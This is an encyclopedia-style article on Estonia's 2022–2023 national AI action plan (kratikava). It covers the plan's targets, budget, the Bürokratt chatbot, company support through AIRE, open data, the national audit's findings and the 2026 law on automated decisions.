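# Estonia's national AI action plan for 2022–2023

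## The plan's origins, measures and budget

Estonia's national AI action plan for 2022–2023 was a two-year government programme to spread the use of artificial intelligence in public bodies and companies. Its Estonian name is *kratikava*, roughly "kratt plan". The first plan covered 2019–2021, and a successor covers 2024–2026. The government committed at least €20 million to the 2022–2023 plan. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications led the work and shared responsibility for it with the Ministry of Justice and the Ministry of Education and Research.

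The plan was probably adopted in the first half of 2022, after the two-year period it covers had begun. The European Commission's *2023 Digital Public Administration factsheets* (2023), a survey of digital government in Europe, gives 2022 as the year the plan came out. *Data as an Enabler*, an early 2022 article from e-Estonia, the country's showcase for its digital state, describes the plan as a draft that would go to the government "within weeks". By May, Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, was presenting objectives for 2023 to a conference in *Building the next generation e-government* (Velsberg, 2022).

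### Kratts and the first plan

In Estonian folklore, according to an e-Estonia factsheet, a kratt is a servant that its master builds out of hay and household objects. A pact with the devil brings it to life, and it then does whatever work the master orders, menial or wicked. The government borrowed the word as its everyday name for a practical AI application. *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI*, a 2019 news report in Estonian World, gives the official meaning as "narrow AI applications", or software that does one kind of job, such as turning speech into text.

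KrattAI is the government's policy and vision for how AI applications should work together in public services. ComplexDiscovery's *Extract from Artificial Intelligence for Estonia* defines it as an "ecosystem of interoperable AI applications" through which people reach digital public services. The idea grew out of the first plan. The European Commission's *Digital Public Administration factsheet 2023 Estonia* (2023) summarises a concept paper on KrattAI, which set out how AI assistants and government services should operate from the user's point of view. The state is trying to build KrattAI through Bürokratt, its chatbot and planned network of virtual assistants. In a set of Estonian slides, Velsberg said the aim was for Estonia to be the first country where people could deal with the state through a conversational kratt.

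An expert group reported in May 2019, and the e-Estonia Council, a government committee on digital policy, approved the first plan on 5 June. In the plan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications put the government's investment at no less than €10 million over the three years. OECD's *Kratikava 2019-2021* describes the plan's four areas: the public sector, companies, skills and research, and law. The second plan kept these four and added data, according to Velsberg's *Building AI powered government* (2023).

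The second plan mainly took over the first plan's results, which became the baselines for 2022–2023. The first plan had aimed for 50 uses of AI in government, 25 organisations using it and five reusable AI components, which are free, open-source building blocks that any public body or firm may use and adapt. According to Velsberg's slides, the results were more than 80 uses, more than 40 organisations and more than 20 components.

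To meet the 2022–2023 plan's headline target of 130 AI projects by the end of 2023, public bodies had to add 25 a year, roughly the rate they had already reached. The total had grown from four projects at four institutions in 2018 to 80 by the end of 2021, or about 25 a year. Growth had been slightly faster since February 2020, when the government counted 27 solutions. Later projects may well have been harder than the early ones, however, so the same rate could have been more difficult to sustain.

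### Who wrote the plan and who oversaw it

An AI task force drafted the plan. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and the Government Office had started the task force together, and over time it added academics, Statistics Estonia, the state's information system authority and companies such as the identity-verification firm Veriff. According to e-Estonia, its members by early 2022 included Velsberg, the government's chief information officer Luukas Ilves, officials from all three ministries and two representatives of the IT industry's trade association. The task force met several times a year, and each ministry delivered its own part of the plan through its own channels.

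A steering group, again under the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, then oversaw the work. According to OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, the group brought together public authorities and key partners, reviewed progress and planned further activities as needed. It reported once a year to two higher bodies, the steering groups for the national Digital Agenda and for research and innovation policy. A full analysis of the government's actions and their results was due at the end of the two years. The first plan had similar oversight, with a yearly overview for the e-Estonia Council.

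The plan set no priority sectors. According to the European Commission's factsheet, every field would benefit from AI, so ranking them was impractical and the government preferred to promote AI in all of them. The strategy's working assumptions, as listed in Velsberg's slides, include using existing measures and adjusting them where necessary, looking to EU-wide initiatives, and making recommendations for two years at a time. One line reads "Socio-economic issues don't need special attention". The programme aimed to get AI used and largely set aside questions such as its effect on jobs. Part of the motive was that Estonia's workforce was slowly shrinking, and both the state and companies hoped AI would let them do the same work with fewer people.

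### Measures and targets in the five areas

The table below lists the plan's targets as given in *Estonia’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023*, a summary by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory. The baseline for reusable components comes from Velsberg's slides, which list the same four public-sector targets with a plus sign after each. A dash means that neither source gives a baseline.

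| Area | Indicator | Baseline | Target for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | AI solutions in public bodies | 80 | 130 |
| Public sector | Institutions using AI | 40 | 60 |
| Public sector | Widely used digital services with AI | – | 10 |
| Public sector | Reusable AI components | 20 | 40 |
| Companies | Digital maturity assessments | – | 180 |
| Companies | Feasibility assessments for AI and robotics | – | 150 |
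| Companies | Pilot and demonstration projects | – | 27 |
| Companies | Industry employees trained in AI | – | 450 |
| Companies | Further AI pilot projects with funding | – | 6–8 |
| Research and education | AI research funding per year | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Research and education | IT doctorates per year | – | 80 |
| Data | Open datasets | 709 | 1,800 |

Estonian public agencies were already using AI in various ways when the plan began. The unemployment agency used it to estimate which jobseekers risked long-term unemployment. Software analysed satellite images to detect whether farmers had cut their hay, which made on-site inspections unnecessary. The parliament's chancellery used speech recognition. The 2022–2023 plan was meant to bring in institutions that had not yet tried AI and to add AI to services that many people use.

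The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications was to supply training courses and guidelines for officials, shared computing resources in the Government Cloud, and reusable AI components, all of which a single agency would struggle to provide for itself. Agencies and private firms can take components for speech recognition, machine translation or sorting incoming messages from the state's public code repository and adapt them. The 40 components in the table include existing ones, so the plan called for about 20 new ones.

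Bürokratt was the most visible measure. The plan called for its launch, and by May 2022 Velsberg had named the police and border guard, the consumer protection authority and the National Library as the bodies for the first chatbots. The long-term aim was to let people reach all government services and information from one place, by voice, in Estonian and other languages, on any common device.

Accounts differ slightly on the ten services that were to gain an AI component. Digital Watch's summary calls them "widely used", e-Estonia's article calls them the ten "most important", and Velsberg's slides call them the "top ten". A service can be important without being widely used, so checking this target later requires a list of the ten services.

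The first plan had concentrated on government, while the second was also meant to reach companies, especially those outside the technology sector. Kristi Talving of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications told e-Estonia that start-ups had taken up AI quickly, but that for traditional companies it was "a completely new concept".

Much of this work fell to AIRE (AI and Robotics Estonia), a publicly funded centre run jointly by three universities, two science parks and a manufacturing competence centre. EU support for it was to start on 1 July 2022, according to TalTech, one of the three universities. AIRE concentrates on manufacturers, and the European Commission describes its approach as "test before invest". A firm first gets a digital maturity assessment, which scores how far it has digitised its work. Advisers then visit and judge whether AI or robotics would suit it. If the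 idea looks promising, AIRE can help to build a small demonstration project before the firm invests heavily. It also offers training and help with finding finance. The plan also provided for development marathons and an accelerator programme for start-ups and other companies with AI projects.

At least two of the plan's company targets appear to be AIRE's own goals scaled down to its two-year period. AIRE (2023) was aiming for 360 maturity assessments by 2025, and the goal in AIRE's *PROGRESS REPORT 30.06.2023* (2023) is 300 suitability assessments over 2022–2025. The plan covered two of those four years, and its targets were exactly half as large, at 180 and 150. AIRE counts assessments rather than companies, and its 360 maturity assessments were to cover at least 150 different companies, some more than once. At the same ratio, the plan's 180 maturity assessments might reach as few as 75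 companies.

In research and education, the Ministry of Education and Research mostly continued its existing work. The plan promised to keep AI research funding at €1.5 million a year, mainly through the IT Academy's research programme. The target of 80 doctorates a year covered all of information technology, so it gives little indication of how many AI specialists the country would gain. The plan also included improving AI teaching in vocational and higher education.

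The plan included language technology because a language with few speakers cannot count on foreign companies to serve it well, and a state chatbot that handles Estonian badly would be of little use. The education ministry had supported this field since 2006. Estonia had also joined the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC and the consortium behind the LUMI supercomputer, and its researchers and companies could use these resources from 2022, according to the successor plan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*.

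**Data** was the new area, under the title "data as an enabler". AI systems learn from data, but public bodies hold a lot that outsiders cannot use because it is unpublished, badly described or not machine-readable. The plan was to publish more open datasets and define a "high value" group that mattered most for training AI. Velsberg counted Estonian-language resources among them. The government also worked on a common standard for describing data and on RIHAKE, a tool that helps public bodies manage their data and meet national requirements.

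The target of 1,800 datasets is about two and a half times the baseline of 709, a little less than the "tripling" that e-Estonia reported. Velsberg put the count at 882 in early 2022, so about a sixth of the planned increase had already happened while the plan was still a draft.

The plan's legal area had tasks but no numerical targets. Estonia had originally meant to write its own AI legislation. Ivo Pilving, writing in the yearbook of the Estonian courts, described a plan to put a bill before parliament by June 2020, and The Baltic Course reported in the same year on the intention to draft a "kratt law". In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act for the whole EU. A national law on the same subject would have duplicated or clashed with it. According to HBKU's *Estonia*, a 2025 country profile that cites the plan's text, the 2022–2023 plan therefore left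 the general rules to the EU and addressed gaps specific to Estonia.

The main legal gap concerned automated decisions. The plan included an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act that would set out when a public body may issue a decision automatically and add formal requirements for handling personal data in such proceedings. Velsberg's slides from May 2022 showed 80 uses of AI but still no fully automated processes. The other legal tasks were to take part in the negotiations on the EU act and to develop rules on civil liability for harm that AI causes.

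### The money

Digital Watch reports at least €20 million for the plan in 2022–2023 and a further €100 million for general digitisation, some of which could go to AI. The successor plan also puts the 2022–2023 budget at €20 million, compared with about €10 million for the first plan. Since the first plan ran for three years and the second for two, yearly funding roughly tripled, from a little over €3 million to €10 million. By comparison, the OECD lists spending of about €75 million a year under Estonia's Digital Agenda 2030, the parent strategy for the whole digital state.

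Digital Watch's summary also lists three grant schemes for companies. The largest provides €56 million for automation. The other two provide €19.84 million for joint research and development projects and €16.48 million for applied research. Together the schemes total €92.32 million, more than four and a half times the plan's own budget.

An accounting rule in the first plan probably explains this. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications wrote that the plan's budget included only existing funding for the planned activities, not all the funding they might need. Some schemes are open to AI projects but do not target them, so nobody can know in advance how much of their money such projects will win. The ministry would add those sums later, in its yearly overviews. The successor plan also counts only available funding. If the 2022–2023 plan did the same, the €20 million is the part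 the government could assign beforehand, and the three grant schemes are general funds to which a company with an AI project could apply.

The €92 million is therefore not a reliable measure of AI spending. A manufacturer could use an automation grant for a conventional robot or a new production line with no AI in it. The grants may also overlap with the €100 million for digitisation, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

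Bürokratt also makes the total harder to calculate, because it is plainly an AI project but EU recovery funds pay for it. The European Commission's *Burokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem* reports a combined €53 million for Bürokratt and a second project, which moves the state's basic IT services to central management and the cloud. Bürokratt's share is AI spending, but some of it falls after 2023, since the assistant was not due until the end of 2025. If the €20 million covers the plan's work on open data and robotics, it is not all AI spending in the strict sense either. The total is best given as at least €20 million over two years for the plan's own measures, plus an unknown part of several larger funds.

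### What the targets count

The plan's best-known target was 130 AI solutions, but sources describe it differently. According to Digital Watch's summary, the plan called for 130 solutions to be "deployed" in public institutions, while Velsberg's slides refer to "use-cases". Looking back in the successor plan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications counts projects that public bodies have "carried out" (*läbi viidud*). The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) uses "developed". If an agency carried out a project, learned that the idea did not work and switched the system off, the project would count as "carried out" but not as "deployed".

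It is also unclear what the baseline counts. In early 2022 Talving spoke of more than 80 "services that use AI", but the same e-Estonia article describes 80 "projects" involving 40 organisations, across the public and private sectors. The ministry's later wording makes "projects" the more likely meaning, so it is safer to read both 80 and 130 as counts of projects, including finished trials, rather than of systems in daily use.

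Counts of this kind suit a two-year plan because officials can collect them easily and a ministry can fairly be held responsible for them. Readers can learn from them what the government intended and where it had allocated money. But no target in the table concerns an effect, such as hours of officials' work saved, faster decisions for citizens or higher output in the firms that AIRE advised. The closest to such a target was AIRE's commitment, made outside the plan, to raise the digital maturity of its client firms by at least 25% by 2025.

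The final analysis should have covered the plan's effects. The OECD's entry, which Estonia's national contact point supplied in July 2025, lists the plan as complete and evaluated, and the evaluation results as not public.

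## Results in government: the official count and the national audit

By the government's own count, public bodies met the plan's main targets. In the successor plan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications reports 130 AI projects in 60 organisations, exactly matching the 2022–2023 targets. It also reports more than 60 reusable components, above the target of 40.

Elsewhere in the same document the ministry gives slightly higher figures of more than 130 projects in more than 65 organisations. Officials may have written that passage later, and public bodies met the targets on either count. A change of wording matters more, because the ministry counts 130 projects "carried out" and, on the same page, uses 130 as the end-of-2023 baseline for AI solutions that public bodies have "applied" (*rakendatud*). The ministry may therefore be counting a trial that an agency abandoned in 2020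 as an applied solution in the new baseline.

The ministry's chapter on the public sector gives no result for the remaining target, which was to add AI to ten widely used services.

The number of components tripled from the baseline of 20 to 60. One of them is an anonymiser, which removes personal details from text. Public bodies have repeatedly reused and developed several components, which saves money, but the ministry acknowledges that components go out of date quickly and that only a few are easy to reuse. Neither the ministry nor the state auditor counts how often components are reused, so the figure of 60 shows only how many are available.

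The ministry also lists weaknesses in how public bodies run AI projects. Agencies duplicate each other's work because they do not know what others are doing. Staff take on AI projects on top of their normal duties. Funding to keep finished systems running is not always secure, and some agencies build what is easy even though it has little effect. The auditors later published much the same conclusions.

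### The National Audit Office's overview

The National Audit Office of Estonia examined AI in government in a joint project with other European audit institutions. Its team read all three AI plans and related strategies, interviewed officials between July and December 2024, and sent an online questionnaire to 58 public organisations. Forty-eight replied, including most ministries and many of the large agencies. The team finished on 17 December 2024, and the overview went to parliament on 30 May 2025.

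Twenty of the 48 organisations had built AI solutions, and the auditors counted fewer than 30 solutions in active use. The Tax and Customs Board had models for detecting VAT refund fraud and labour tax fraud, and software to search customs X-rays for contraband. The Environment Agency and its IT centre used AI to identify animals in trail-camera pictures, then used the results to estimate how many of each species lived in an area.

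Even the figure of 30 is uncertain. In the body of the overview, it is the number of solutions in active use, but in the summary it is the approximate number that the organisations had created, most of which were still in testing. If the summary is right, fewer than 15 were in regular use.

The auditors also examined the government's public list of AI solutions on kratid.ee. The list had more than 130 entries from 53 organisations, 35 of them public authorities. Nobody had updated it for two to three years. It included systems that their owners had since switched off, and several specialists told the auditors that some entries were not AI at all.

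The list supports the official results only weakly for two further reasons. It names 53 organisations, while the ministry reports 60 or more than 65. Its age is also hard to reconcile with the official count. If the list was last updated two to three years before the second half of 2024, the update took place between mid-2021 and the end of 2022, yet the government counted only 80 projects at the end of 2021. Either officials added about 50 entries during 2022, twice the usual yearly rate, or the list and the count followed different rules.

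The auditors asked the 20 organisations that had built AI solutions what benefits they saw. Of these, 95% named a lighter workload for staff, 85% better use of data, 80% better decisions and 75% faster services, but only 45% named cost savings. These are the opinions of organisations that chose to build the systems. The auditors were much less favourable, concluding that most solutions were still in testing and did not yet bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions. The organisations may have been describing benefits they expected. A pilot can also save one team some time without visibly changing an agency's budget.

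The same 20 organisations most often named poor data as an obstacle (80%), followed by funding (65%) and a lack of technical knowledge (60%). Half named legal restrictions. Of all 48 respondents, 38 rated their own data as only satisfactory or poor, and a third were doing nothing to assess or improve it. The auditors cite health records, where doctors enter much of the information as free text, which is difficult for software to analyse. Data was the new area in the 2022–2023 plan, so this result is disappointing a year after the plan ended, although two years was too short to repair decades of records.

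The skills problem makes it harder to come up with ideas for AI systems as well as to build them. The people who know a process best are usually the ones who could suggest where AI would help, but many do not know what it can do. Ministries told the auditors that few ideas came from their own staff. Agencies also struggle to write a good order for an AI system when nobody on the buying side understands the technology.

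The legal difficulties mostly concern personal data. An agency needs a lawful basis for using such data both to train a model and to run it. The auditors found that many organisations did not know the rules well enough and tended to drop projects when unsure. The obstacle is therefore partly the law itself and partly a lack of legal advice, which a ministry could provide fairly cheaply.

Many projects on the official list came to nothing because of how they were funded. EU grants paid for most AI development in government. These grants typically cover the first version of a system, but in most cases agencies cannot spend them on upgrades or maintenance and must pay for those from their own budgets. If an agency cannot do so, the system becomes outdated and staff stop using it. A target based on the number of projects favours building first versions, which the grants cover, over maintaining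 them. Of the 48 organisations, 37 also had no strategy or plan for AI, so they had probably not set aside money for later years.

Meanwhile, officials had started using ready-made foreign AI tools. Thirty-five of the 48 organisations were using or had used ChatGPT, and 17 had used Microsoft's Copilot. In all, 41 used such tools, twice as many as had built AI solutions themselves, and 33 had no internal rules for using them safely. The plan's targets were set just before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and did not cover this kind of use. By 2024, a count of purpose-built projects left out what may have been the most common use of AI in Estonian government offices.

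### Why 130 and 30 are not directly comparable

Dividing 30 by 130 does not give the share of Estonia's AI projects that survived, because the ministry and the auditors counted different things in different places.

The ministry's figure is cumulative, so it includes projects that have ended. The auditors' figure covers solutions in use in 2024. It could include some that agencies switched on that year, which are not in the ministry's count because that stops at the end of 2023.

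The official list and the audit also covered different organisations. Health is the largest category on the list, with 27 entries, or about a fifth of the total. Yet the 20 organisations that told the auditors they had built AI include no health bodies. The Health Board, the State Agency of Medicines and the Ministry of Social Affairs all replied to the survey but are not among the 20. Most of the 27 health projects therefore probably came from hospitals or other bodies outside the survey. Local governments, universities and the police are not among the respondents either. Some of these bodies may well have used AI daily, in which case the total for the whole public sector would be higher than the auditors' figure.

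The auditors define AI more strictly than the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does. They regard the ability to learn as essential, so they class a system with fixed inputs and outputs that cannot adapt as automation. Under the Act, a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. A model that developers train once on old tax returns and then leave unchanged easily fits the EU definition, but it meets the auditors' definition only if training beforehand counts as learning. This disagreement may partly explain the specialists' doubts about the official list. The auditors do not say how many entries were in dispute, describing them as "many" in the summary but "several" in the main text.

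The figure of 130 is reasonable evidence that Estonian public bodies tried AI widely and that the government met its target in terms of projects carried out, but it does not show that 130 systems were running at the end of 2023. The auditors' figure is good evidence that working AI was still rare in central government a year later. It cannot show what proportion of all projects failed, which would require checking the status of each entry on the official list.

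The ministry may since have begun to do this. The overview contains no formal reply from it, but the auditors note that officials were already updating the list. This work produced a form, *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade*, which the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) filled in for Bürokratt. Public bodies were asked to use the form to describe, by 14 February 2025, the algorithms they already used, so that the government could publish the answers on kratid.ee. One of the first questions is whether the system is in use.

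### Bürokratt

Bürokratt was the most widely used AI solution developed in Estonia among the organisations the auditors surveyed. The government published its vision for the system in February 2020. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *Burokratt* (2025), people should be able to ask a question without knowing which institution is responsible, and the system should automatically direct them to the right source. A person who moves house, for example, might otherwise have to visit several agencies' websites.

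In its basic form, Bürokratt is a chatbot that a public body adds to its website. Staff at that body train it on the questions people ask, so the quality of its answers depends heavily on how much work they put in. When it cannot help, it passes the person to a customer service representative, according to RIA's June 2026 page *Artificial Intelligence*. RIA develops the software, and the chatbots mostly run in the Government Cloud.

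Connecting these chatbots in a network is the ambitious part. If someone asks the tax board's chatbot about a passport, the system has to identify the question as one for the police and pass it on. The successor plan called for software that would send at least 90% of enquiries to the right place, first within a single body by mid-2024 and then between bodies by the end of that year. It also called for a link to a general-purpose language model by mid-2024 and to the anonymiser by early 2025.

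EU recovery money paid for much of this. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Objectives of the Recovery Facility* lists €10 million for the Bürokratt programme. The European Commission gives a combined figure of €53 million for Bürokratt and moving basic state IT services to the cloud, so most of that money seems to be for the cloud move. By the time of the audit, the state had spent more than €6 million on Bürokratt.

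Take-up of Bürokratt was slow. When the 2022–2023 plan ended, eight client organisations were using a first working version, with six services connected to it. A year later, the auditors found ten organisations using it. The state had by then spent over €600,000 per organisation. This comparison is a little unfair, since a shared platform costs most at the start and others can join later, but it shows how much the project depended on more organisations joining.

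The successor plan's targets for Bürokratt were 100 institutions and 180 connected services by the end of 2026. These were very ambitious, since Bürokratt had gained about two organisations in 2024 and needed 90 more in the following two years. In March 2026, according to the OECD, it was running in 22 "service environments". One institution may have several of these, but even if each belonged to a different institution, Bürokratt had reached less than a quarter of its target for institutions with nine months left.

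The technology also changed during the project. RIA had designed Bürokratt before large language models became widely available, and a chatbot that staff had to train question by question looked dated beside ChatGPT. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications noted in the successor plan that generative AI had greatly raised agencies' expectations of Bürokratt. RIA therefore had to rebuild how the assistant answered questions while still trying to sign up users.

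By September 2025 this had made some progress. Markko Liutkevičius, whom the auditors had interviewed as head of RIA's machine learning unit, reported in his slides *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides* (2025) that a version with a language model was live on one institution's website and that more than ten other institutions were testing it. It answered only from the institution's own data, which was meant to prevent invented answers. The team had found a workable way to anonymise text but was still developing the parts needed to connect the chatbots. The network was at least nine months behind the successor plan's deadline for passing enquiries between institutions.

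Research on Bürokratt deals more with how the state organised the project than with how well it serves people. In the peer-reviewed case study *Technology Push in AI-Enabled Services*, Dreyling, Tammet and Pappel (2024) used interviews and documents to examine the project's planning and the technical connections it required. "Technology push" means innovation that starts from what a technology can do rather than what users have asked for. The term fits a project whose vision paper came years before most agencies had a chatbot. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025), a preprint, compares Bürokratt, which its promoters had called the "Siri of public digital services", with Kringla, a more specialised Swedish public-sector chatbot. The preprint describes difficulties in coordinating municipalities, state agencies and national strategists, and a new job of "chatbot trainer" that emerged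 between the technical and administrative sides.

There is little public evidence on whether Bürokratt gives good answers. The OECD's entry reports positive effects in most of the 22 service environments but gives no figures. The project team tracks how often people contact institutions and how many questions get a correct answer, and acknowledges that a correct answer may still leave someone dissatisfied. The lessons listed in the entry include that Estonians expect a lot from a state that is already highly digital, and that meeting public-sector security and data protection standards can take longer than planned.

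In 2026 the upgrade was still under way. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (June 2026) describes work on using a language model to coordinate Bürokratt's responses and look up information in government data systems. The long-term idea is for it to direct AI agents belonging to different agencies. In November 2026 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs rated popular AI applications and put Bürokratt on its "yellow" list of tools to use with caution, alongside ChatGPT and Claude, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026). Liutkevičius had presented data protection and reliable answers as strengths of the new version, so a rating no better than ChatGPT's is awkward for the state.

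### The Government Cloud roadmap

The plan promised shared computing resources so that the state would not pay for the same equipment many times. As a first step, the ministry was to draw up a roadmap for AI infrastructure in the Government Cloud by September 2023.

The roadmap for the infrastructure work missed its original deadline. The successor plan moved the deadline to the third quarter of 2024 and set aside €800,000 for the work. When the auditors finished in December 2024, there was still no roadmap. The state's IT centre told them that the work was at the analysis stage, and it was unclear whether it would produce anything practical.

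The delay probably did little harm at first. Most of the agencies' AI solutions were small enough to run on computers they already had, and 25 of the 48 organisations used their existing infrastructure for AI. Eleven used the Government Cloud, mainly for Bürokratt. The auditors did not consider infrastructure a significant obstacle at the time, though eight of the 20 organisations with their own AI solutions named it as one. The auditors expected infrastructure needs to grow as agencies took on larger models, and many organisations already lacked the money for high-performance computing.

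### The missing evaluation

The National Audit Office of Estonia states that the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications had not prepared any reports on how it carried out either the first or the second AI plan, although the steering group was supposed to report every year. However, the OECD's entry for the 2022–2023 plan lists an evaluation with unpublished results.

Both statements could be true. The auditors finished their work in December 2024 and the entry dates from July 2025, so officials may have carried out an evaluation in between. They may also have had an internal review that they did not regard as an implementation report. But the entry still describes the final analysis as something that "will be conducted", a year and a half after the plan ended. It is therefore weak evidence that the full analysis took place, and outside readers cannot check any conclusions the analysis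 may have reached.

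## Results in business, research, data and law

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications published results for its main public-sector targets but not for its company targets. In the successor plan, the ministry says the baselines for the company indicators show the position on 31 December 2023, but it gives no baselines, only targets for 2026. The plan therefore does not show whether AIRE completed its 150 feasibility assessments and 27 demonstration projects, or how many of the six to eight further pilots went ahead.

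### Support for companies

The state's focused support for AI in business began in 2015, when it set up STACC, a research centre that brought companies and universities together to work on data processing. AIRE followed in the second half of 2022, after a one-year trial that the ministry describes as very successful. AIRE is part of an EU-wide network of digital innovation hubs, so its specialists can draw on the experience of hubs in other countries.

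A feasibility assessment starts from a company's business problem, such as how a sawmill could use cameras to spot flawed boards. If the idea advances to a demonstration project, researchers from AIRE's partner universities contribute, and part of the result becomes public. The ministry warns that demonstration projects carry a high risk for the company.

The AI development programme at Tehnopol, a science park in Tallinn, also started in 2022. It helps pay for pilot projects and runs an accelerator, a fixed-length training and mentoring course for teams building a business around AI. While AIRE concentrates on manufacturers, Tehnopol divides its pilot support equally between manufacturing and service companies in the state's priority fields for research and innovation. Under the successor plan's terms, each pilot receives €15,000–50,000 and the company must also contribute. If the same terms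 applied in 2022–2023, six to eight pilots would have cost the state between €90,000 and €400,000, at most 2% of the plan's €20 million.

According to the ministry, 20–30% of the accelerator's participants raise private investment within a year. But accelerators choose promising teams, and some of these would have found investors anyway.

AIRE had little time to reach its targets. It had been open for about 18 months when the plan ended, so it would have needed more than eight assessments a month to reach 150 and about one demonstration every three weeks to reach 27. Projects from the trial year may also have counted, which would have made the targets easier to reach. The successor plan sets a lower yearly pace for both activities, which weakly suggests that the original pace was hard to maintain.

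The ministry acknowledges weaknesses in this support. It had not yet decided how to share the results of AIRE's demonstrations with other companies, so a successful trial might benefit only the firm that hosted it. Few suppliers had the skills to build AI systems. Many companies also did not know their production costs at a given moment, so they lacked data that AI projects need.

Concentrating on manufacturing also involved a trade-off. The sector makes up about 15% of the economy, and its labour productivity was 56% of the EU level, compared with 78% for Estonian companies as a whole in 2019. Manufacturers therefore had the most to gain, but they used less data than other companies and had more catching up to do. When the ministry wrote the successor plan, the economy had been shrinking for seven quarters, which probably left many manufacturers with less money for risky projects.

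### AI use among Estonian companies

The ministry reported that 5.2% of Estonian companies used at least one AI technology in 2023. It took the figure from the Digital Economy and Society Index, the European Commission's comparison of member states based on Eurostat data.

In the same passage, the ministry puts the EU average at 6.4% and adds in brackets that "it" was 2.8% in 2021. Grammatically, "it" refers to the EU average, but the passage is about Estonia's progress, so 2.8% is more likely to be Estonia's earlier figure. If so, Estonia's share nearly doubled in two years but stayed below the EU average. Otherwise, the passage gives no earlier figure for Estonia. Because of this ambiguity, the 5.2% is safer to rely on than any growth rate calculated from the passage.

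The survey leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which make up about 94% of all companies in Estonia and in the EU. The ministry calls them small and medium-sized enterprises, but the usual EU term is micro-enterprises. The 5.2% applies only to the remaining 6%, so the survey's AI users are about three in every thousand Estonian companies. The survey doesn't show how many of the smallest firms used AI. The ministry believes they were less able to adopt it, which is plausible for custom-built systems but less so for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

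The 2023 figure is also too early to show the plan's effect on companies. AIRE and the Tehnopol programme had only recently started, and a company that had just finished a feasibility assessment might not yet have been using AI.

Later figures are hard to attribute to the plan because generative AI spread widely after 2023, and companies could start using it without state help. The ministry notes that 53% of companies using AI had it as part of business software they had bought. A company can therefore count as an AI user in the statistics because its software supplier added a feature, even if the company has had no contact with AIRE.

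A rise in Estonia's share would therefore not show that the plan worked. Comparing Estonia with its neighbours would help only a little, because every EU country has to offer AI support through at least one hub in the same network. A better test would compare the companies that AIRE advised with similar Estonian manufacturers that it did not advise, and follow both over time. Companies that ask for advice are probably keener on AI to begin with, so the comparison would need to include some that applied but did not get a place.

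### Research, language technology and data

In research, meeting the plan's target of €1.5 million a year would have kept AI funding flat, and rising prices would have reduced what the money could buy.

The successor plan describes a research system with good scientists but too few of them. Universities lacked teaching staff and money to hire leading experts from abroad, and they produced too few data analysts. Much research depended on short projects, which made it hard to build lasting teams. Research institutions tended to prefer basic research to the applied work that companies needed. According to the ministry, it takes one to three years to train teachers and prepare courses for a new technology. A two-year plan could therefore start such changes but was unlikely to show their results.

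Computing power was less of a constraint. Estonia has a 1% share of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and had used about 40% of that share by the end of 2023. The ministry nevertheless lists queues for training AI models as a future risk. With most of the share unused, a shortage of people and projects able to use it seems a better explanation for slow progress at that point. The 40% figure does not measure AI research alone, since scientists also use supercomputers for work such as climate modelling and chemistry.

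Language technology has produced more tools that are in daily use. The National Audit Office of Estonia found that Estonian Public Broadcasting was using speech recognition for live subtitles and for public transcripts of archived programmes. The National Library had software that tags articles automatically. The University of Tartu had developed free components for machine translation and speech, and TalTech had developed one for fast transcription. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the 2022–2023 plan, because state support for the field began long before it.

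To reach the target of 1,800 open datasets, public bodies had to publish another 918 after early 2022, more than doubling the count. According to the ministry's summary of the work, which gives no total, officials trained data managers, introduced RIHAKE in more public bodies, improved the open data portal and helped agencies publish their data. The ministry also reports that access to open data, including language resources, had improved rapidly. This suggests that the number of datasets rose, but is not enough to show that it doubled.

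Even 1,800 datasets might still have been hard to use. The ministry acknowledges that public bodies had not agreed on quality criteria for their data or set a deadline for meeting them. Combining data from different registers was difficult. Companies were also unsure which uses of open data were legal, and some avoided sharing data or working with others for fear of breaking the law.

### The law on automated decisions

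The ministry says Estonian officials took an active part in drafting AI rules in the EU and the Council of Europe, as the plan had promised. The ministry does not report which changes Estonia sought or obtained. Digital Watch also lists the amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act among the plan's legal tasks. Parliament did not pass that amendment until 2026.

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how public bodies make decisions about people and companies. Some special laws already allowed computers to make decisions in particular fields, but the Act had no rule on when this was acceptable. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, describes an automated procedure as one in which an IT system makes the decision without direct human intervention. For a motor vehicle tax, for example, the system calculates the tax, records the decision in a database and shows the owner when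 to pay. This doesn't require AI, and the new rules are "technology-neutral", meaning they cover ordinary software as well as systems that learn from data.

The amendment took much longer than planned. The deadline for sending a bill to the government moved to the end of 2024, and then to 2025. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs asked for comments on a draft around the end of 2025. The constitutional committee of parliament (the Riigikogu) held a hearing on 2 June 2026 and proposed a final vote for 17 June. Parliament then passed the bill by 46 votes to seven, with two abstentions, about four years after the amendment was first promised and two and a half years after the plan ended.

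A general rule can speed up decisions that follow directly from facts the state already holds, since an official who retypes those facts adds delay and possibly mistakes. The stronger argument for the rule is legal clarity, because public bodies were already automating decisions in several fields, and without one people's rights could depend on which agency they were dealing with. Under the new act, agencies must explain how the automated procedure works, so that people know why they received a decision and how to challenge it. People also have a right to contact a human at the agency and to be heard.

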